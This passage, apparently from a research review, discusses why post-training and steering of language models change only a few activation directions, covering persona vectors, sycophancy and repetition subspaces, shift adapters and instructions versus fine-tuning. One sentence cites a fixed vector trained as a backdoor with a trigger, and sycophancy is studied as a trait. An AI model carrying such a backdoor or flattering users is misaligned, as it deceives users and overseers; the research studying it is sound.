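| Instruction tuning, Altaf | weight rank | stable rank about 10% of the maximum | none attempted | noise, Wikipedia text, code |

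None of these cases passed the test of completeness. Most passed only the test of sufficiency, and often the only comparison was with an unmodified model, so a different change of the same size might have worked as well. The dimension counts also measure different things, so an explanation of one may not explain the others. This section discusses five explanations, several of which could be true at once.

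### Post-training selects among directions that pretraining built

One explanation, which applies the superficial alignment hypothesis to activations, is that a base model already has directions for a helpful expert, a rude stranger and many other writers, and post-training only adjusts how strongly each one is active. Adjusting existing directions takes far fewer numbers than building new ones. The explanation predicts that the directions exist before post-training, that a small update works only once pretraining has built the directions it selects, and that small updates cannot teach anything new.

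Persona vectors fit the first prediction, since usable ones appear very early in pretraining. Refusal fits it less well, because OLMo-3's refusal direction barely resembles the one computed from its base model.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the second prediction on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. At each checkpoint they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter and a "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it at every token. One set of tasks required answers in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of the scripts and the shift adapter only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter could produce 38 to 41. LoRA, the more flexible update, could therefore teach the early model scripts that a constant shift could not, but this advantage disappeared with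 further pretraining. The timing differed for other abilities. At 9 billion tokens, a shift raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%, but neither kind of adapter helped with science questions until much later.

The third prediction fails in its simple form. Gröger and colleagues also trained adapters on a letter cipher and a lookup table with invented rules that pretraining could not have contained. The shift adapter learned these as well as LoRA did. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* explains the success of steering vectors in mathematics by assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. The shift adapter's success on invented rules counts against that assumption. Together, the vectors for all layers contain tens of thousands of numbers, enough to store a small table for the base model to use. Gröger and colleagues therefore say that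 a constant vector has brought out an existing ability only if it also works on inputs that were not in the training data.

### Rewriting or reweighting

If post-training only selects, it should leave the relevant directions where they were and change how the model uses them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, turn this into a measurement. They approximate the probability of a behaviour as

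p(behaviour | x) ≈ S(β·(z + τ)), with z = Uᵀφ(x)

where S is the logistic function and φ(x) contains the activations of a few MLP neurons that predict the behaviour. The columns of U span the behaviour's subspace, z is the position of an input within it, β sets how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour, and τ shifts the threshold. Training rewrites the behaviour if it moves U, and reweights it if it changes z, β or τ.

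Suppose the subspace has one dimension, with β = 2 and τ = −3. An input at z = 2 produces the behaviour with probability S(−2), or 12%. Moving the input to z = 4 raises this to 88%, and so does changing τ to −1 with z still at 2. Both changes are reweighting, because the direction stays the same.

Wang, Yang and colleagues studied sycophancy and repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Across 23 models, 20 to 61 neurons were enough to predict repetition, and 42 to 101 were enough for sycophancy. Half the models needed no more than 16 components to cover 90% of the variance in the repetition neurons' activations, and half needed no more than 8 for the sycophancy neurons. The researchers then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour. After DPO, the subspace for the behaviour had an average overlap of 0.939 with the original. After supervised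 fine-tuning the overlap was only 0.745, and later DPO did not move the subspace back. They conclude that supervised training tends to rewrite the subspace, while reward-based training mostly reweights it.

The comparison does not control for how much the behaviour changed. On one of the paper's scores for sycophancy, supervised models trained to be more and less sycophantic ended at 0.886 and 0.442, while the two DPO models ended at 0.370 and 0.342. DPO may have preserved the subspace because it hardly changed the behaviour. "Rewriting" is also a strong word for the effect of supervised training, since the original subspace still separated examples with and without the behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the new one did. The results are consistent with post-training reusing most of the existing structure and moving some of it.

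### The training signal carries little information

A change that takes only a few bits to describe needs only a few trained numbers. This is the best account of why training 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics, since a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. On this account, reinforcement learning should need smaller updates than training on example answers, as the TinyLoRA experiments found. But tiny adapters also learned well from a teacher's feedback on every token, so the size of the update must depend on how much the model has to store rather than on how much information the feedback carries.

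The explanation accounts for small numbers of trained parameters but does little to explain rank. For example, Altaf's DPO updates had almost the same stable rank whether the preference labels were real or half of them had been swapped.

Random search shows the difference between information and rank more clearly. Gröger and colleagues repeated a method by Gan and Isola that adds random noise to a model's weights, scores 300 noisy versions on a task and keeps the best 20. Choosing one version out of 300 takes just over eight bits, but the noise added to each weight matrix has full rank, meaning it changes the matrix in every direction. In 12 of 18 models, the search found versions that still did better on new GSM8K problems. On average, only a fifth of the selected versions kept their advantage, so luck in scoring may account for some of them. If the effect is real, a few bits are enough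 to select a useful full-rank change.

### One shift suits almost every prompt

An assistant should be polite, helpful and fluent in nearly every conversation. If post-training mostly sets such defaults, the model needs much the same internal change for every prompt, and adding one vector can produce that change. This explanation predicts that a trained adapter adds nearly the same vector to every input, and that replacing the adapter's output with its average across inputs preserves the behaviour. The rise in mentions of goblins fits this explanation well, since they became more common by about the same factor with and without the prompt under which training had rewarded them.

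Gröger and colleagues tested the prediction by splitting what an adapter adds into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average input to the matrix. The first part is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. They trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, then kept only one of the two parts at every adapted matrix. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement remained.

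| What the adapter learned | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in a given language | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| Made-up ciphers and lookup tables | 74% | 26% |

The shared part was enough to produce most of the improvement, but it was not necessary on reasoning and knowledge tasks. Two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75% of the gain on those tasks. The unadapted models averaged 62.0% accuracy on them, while shift adapters trained from scratch averaged 74.6%, within 0.1 points of rank-8 LoRA. On one small Qwen model, the shift adapter had 43,008 trained parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million.

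These results support the idea of a constant shift but weaken the reason given for it. The shared part preserved 92% of the model's ability to return the last word of a prompt, even though the answer changes with each prompt. The shift seems to activate a rule that the model then applies to each input, so a constant shift can be enough even when the behaviour varies widely between inputs.

Every adapter in this experiment also had a single task, and every input called for that task. A default behaviour must also stay inactive where it would be wrong. A vector that made a model refuse every request, for example, would be useless as safety training. The fixed vector that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained as a backdoor shows that a constant shift can produce conditional behaviour, at least for a simple trigger. Ordinary preference training seems to need more than a constant shift, since a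 fixed vector reduced the loss much less than an input-dependent adapter in the experiments by Ferrao and colleagues.

### Gradient training concentrates its own updates

Low-dimensional updates could also result from how networks learn, regardless of the task. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is the rank-1 product δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for a batch is the sum of many such products and can have a high rank, but any component the tokens share adds up faster than the rest.

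Suppose each x is a common vector μ of length 1 plus a random vector of length 3, and each δ is a common vector d of length 1 plus a random vector of length 3. Over 10,000 tokens, the common parts add up to 10,000 dμᵀ. The products of the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a sum of size about √10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900. One direction dominates the total even though the common part is a minor component of each token. The update adds a multiple of d proportional to μ·x, which is similar for all inputs with a large component along μ. Under these assumptions, gradient descent produces an almost constant shift as well as a concentrated update. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient entry by entry, so the real effect will differ in size.

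Updates may be concentrated because gradient descent moves mostly within a small subspace. If so, they should be concentrated even when the data teach nothing useful. Altaf's control results are consistent with this, and scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates of all. Altaf cites earlier findings that gradient descent behaves this way but does not test the mechanism.

Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping offer further support in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*. They fine-tuned two RoBERTa models with adapters of every size from rank 1 to full rank, and found that the stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the rank LoRA allowed. They attribute this to training favouring low-rank updates. But some of the gap would appear even without training, because the product of two random square matrices has a stable rank of only about 15% of its full rank. Results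 for high-rank adapters should therefore also be compared with a noise baseline.

Updates can be concentrated in some directions without being low-rank. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen model, 90% of an average update's squared size was spread over 54% of the maximum number of directions, compared with 72% for noise. When Gröger and colleagues trained updates without a rank limit, the median stable rank was 47, yet the shared part made up 95% of the squared size of what the updates added to activations. An update that could act on many directions may therefore act mostly on one for the inputs it receives.

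Nor does the mechanism explain why the strongest direction should be useful, since training on scrambled text produces one too.

### The measurement returns few dimensions whatever is there

Subtracting one average from another always gives one vector. For example, an assistant might have two unrelated habits, adding warnings and writing lists, and show each on half of all prompts. A separate coordinate of the activations controls each habit. The coordinate is 4 when the habit is active and 0 otherwise, and the habit appears in the answer whenever its coordinate exceeds 3. A base model shows neither habit, so its activations are always (0, 0).

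The assistant's average activation and the difference in means, r, are both (2, 2). The table shows the effects of adding 2r to the assistant's activations and of removing their component along r.

| Habits active on the prompt | Activation | With 2r added | With the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| warnings only | (4, 0) | (8, 4) | (2, −2) |
| lists only | (0, 4) | (4, 8) | (−2, 2) |
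| both | (4, 4) | (8, 8) | (0, 0) |

Adding the vector produces both warnings and lists on every prompt, and removing its direction stops both. The single direction therefore passes the tests for being sufficient and necessary for "assistant style", even though the style has two independent features. It fails the test for completeness because an answer with only warnings and an answer with only a list have the same projection onto it. A researcher could find the second dimension by contrasting answers with and without warnings while keeping lists constant.

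Something similar may have happened with steering vectors for the assistant's general tone. The example also shows why steering on one trait can change others.

High similarity between activation shifts can also be misleading evidence for a constant shift, because adapters with random weights produce it too. In Gröger and colleagues' experiment, the change that a trained adapter caused had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the mean change across inputs, but random adapters scored 0.84. The inputs to a layer share a large common component, μ, and any linear map carries it through to the outputs. If μ accounts for 80% of the average squared length of the inputs, a typical random matrix will approximately preserve that share in the outputs. Comparing separately trained adapters is more informative. LoRA's shared part had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the vectors of a shift adapter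 trained on the same task, compared with 0.06 for random adapters.

Clear separation between two sets of examples in activation space doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. How far apart the two sets of examples behind each vector were had no measurable relation to how well steering worked (r = −0.05).

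Measurement methods cannot explain every result in the opening table. Thirteen trained numbers are few regardless of how the activations are analysed, and Nadaf's persona subspace had effects that random subspaces of the same dimension did not. Tests that allow for several directions also sometimes find several, as with refusal in general contexts. The measurement explanation applies most strongly to results that rely on a single subtraction, an average over many answers, or a comparison without a random control.

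### Steering and weight updates in one framework

If a weight update mostly adds a constant vector, steering and fine-tuning should behave alike. Xu and colleagues write both as changes to a linear layer's weights and bias. They varied the strength of each change and measured two quantities, preference and utility. Suppose a question has two matching answers, one that shows a trait and one that does not, and the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋. Preference is ln(P₊/P₋), and utility is the log-odds of giving either answer, which has probability P₊ + P₋.

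Suppose P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02, so the odds in favour of the trait are 3 to 1 and the sum is 0.08. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, the odds rise to 30 to 1 but the sum falls to 0.031. The model now favours the trait answer more strongly over the other, but is less likely to give either. Utility is an imperfect measure of quality, because switching to a third, equally good answer would also lower it.

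For steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct updates to one matrix, preference at first changed in proportion to the strength of the intervention and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that small shifts keep activations within the region that the later layers can handle, and that large shifts push them out of it. Their formula fits the curves closely, with most R² values above 0.95. However, it has several adjustable constants, and a close fit does not establish the mechanism.

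The training objective mattered more than the form of the change. With the researchers' own objective, the three forms scored between 1.62 and 1.65 out of 2 for Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, a test of adding a named concept to a model's answers. A difference-in-means vector scored 1.06. Gröger and colleagues found a larger gap across 18 models, where trained shifts scored 0.68 on average for producing the target behaviour and the best vectors computed from activations reached 0.17. So when a difference-in-means vector fails, the behaviour may still have a single direction that the subtraction missed.

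Steering and weight updates are not interchangeable. Adila and colleagues trained the two together, expecting them to complement each other. At first both learned nearly the same subspace, and combining them brought little benefit. Forcing them to use perpendicular subspaces improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either method alone. This supports both halves of the unified view, since the two methods tend to learn the same solution but can achieve more together when they learn different ones. Kunda and colleagues used the connection between the methods to convert adapters for several behaviours into vectors and add them up, which controlled combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

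### Why instructions can fail where training succeeds

The effect of a prompt can also be measured as a shift in activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model answer with an instruction in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the second run's activations from the first's gives the shift that the instruction caused at each token. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the shift in Llama-3.2-3B was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Other traits and models showed a similar pattern.

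One would expect this from the architecture. An instruction can influence a later token only through attention, which takes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens, so its contribution depends on the current activation and the rest of the text. A trained change to the weights applies at every token, although its effect may vary with the input.

An instruction that affects some places in a text more than others could leave a habit partly in place. Suppose an essay has 200 places where an em dash is possible, and the model uses one 5% of the time, for 10 dashes in total. Lowering the logit of the dash by 3 everywhere would leave about 0.5 dashes. Lowering it by 3 at only 140 of the places would leave about 3.4. That is close to the rate that remained when Freeburg banned em dashes for GPT-4.1, but the numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the effect of that ban token by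 token.

Unevenness is often an advantage. Heyman and Vandeputte imitated instructions with steering whose strength depends on the activation:

x′ = x + α · max(0, w·x + c) · s

This adds a multiple of one fixed vector s, as a rank-1 update does, but only at tokens where w·x + c is positive. On requests for particular formats, compliance across four models was 11% to 19% with a constant vector at one layer, hardly better than with no steering. It was 55% to 66% with the token-dependent version, 62% to 86% with instructions alone, and 83% to 93% with both. Steering can therefore add to the effect of an instruction, although the gain does not show where in the text the instruction was too weak.

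Instructions usually do well in direct comparisons. Heyman and Vandeputte collected these scores, from 0 to 2, for adding 500 concepts to answers on AxBench. Each trained method had 72 examples per concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | – |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| LoRA, preference training | 0.79 | 0.63 |
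| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Token-dependent steering, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |

On the larger model, an instruction clearly beat both kinds of LoRA. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that prompting worked better than steering overall, and that the gap grew as the target became more specific. On Gemma-2-9B, the score of a difference-in-means vector fell from 2.76 for the broadest targets to 0.07 for the most specific ones, while prompting stayed around 3.0. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 for steering, 87.9 for prompting) but was much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 for steering, 89.1 for prompting), which takes knowledge as well as manner. For style, steering could produce double spacing but did worse than instructions at writing in capital letters.

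These studies mostly involve adding a behavior. Removing a habit is a different problem, because post-training supports the habit wherever it could occur. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) treats the default assistant as a prior that competes with the system prompt. Its method compares the logits under the requested persona with those under a default prompt and amplifies the difference, which suppresses generic assistant words. This assumes that the instruction already shifts the logits in the right direction, but not far enough.

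Style instructions may be harder for a model to follow in longer responses. When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used them at nearly twice the rate in long essays as in short ones. Two plausible causes are that the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text as the essay grows, and that any dash the model writes becomes part of the context for the next sentence. Neither has been tested directly.

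Instructions also describe a goal that the model may not be able to recognise while writing. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* makes this point about requests such as "act like a child", which imply many constraints that no user could list. A readability score poses the same problem. Training examples avoid it by showing the finished result.

Acting at every token may not fully explain why training works. On six reasoning and knowledge tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that adapters kept 83% of their improvement when active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when active only during the answer. Training on these tasks therefore worked mainly by changing how the model processed the question. Stylistic habits recur throughout long answers and may depend more on what happens during writing, but the experiment did not test them. The same study found that examples in a prompt shift activations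 in a direction almost perpendicular to LoRA's shared part, so prompts and training can produce similar behaviour by shifting activations in different directions.

Fine-tuning can succeed where an instruction fails simply because it can apply a stronger correction. The model's earlier training determines how strongly an instruction affects it, and the user cannot raise that strength at will. Fine-tuning measures the remaining error after every step and keeps adjusting the model until the error is small. It can therefore remove even a habit that depends on many directions, so its success alone is weak evidence that the habit was low-dimensional.
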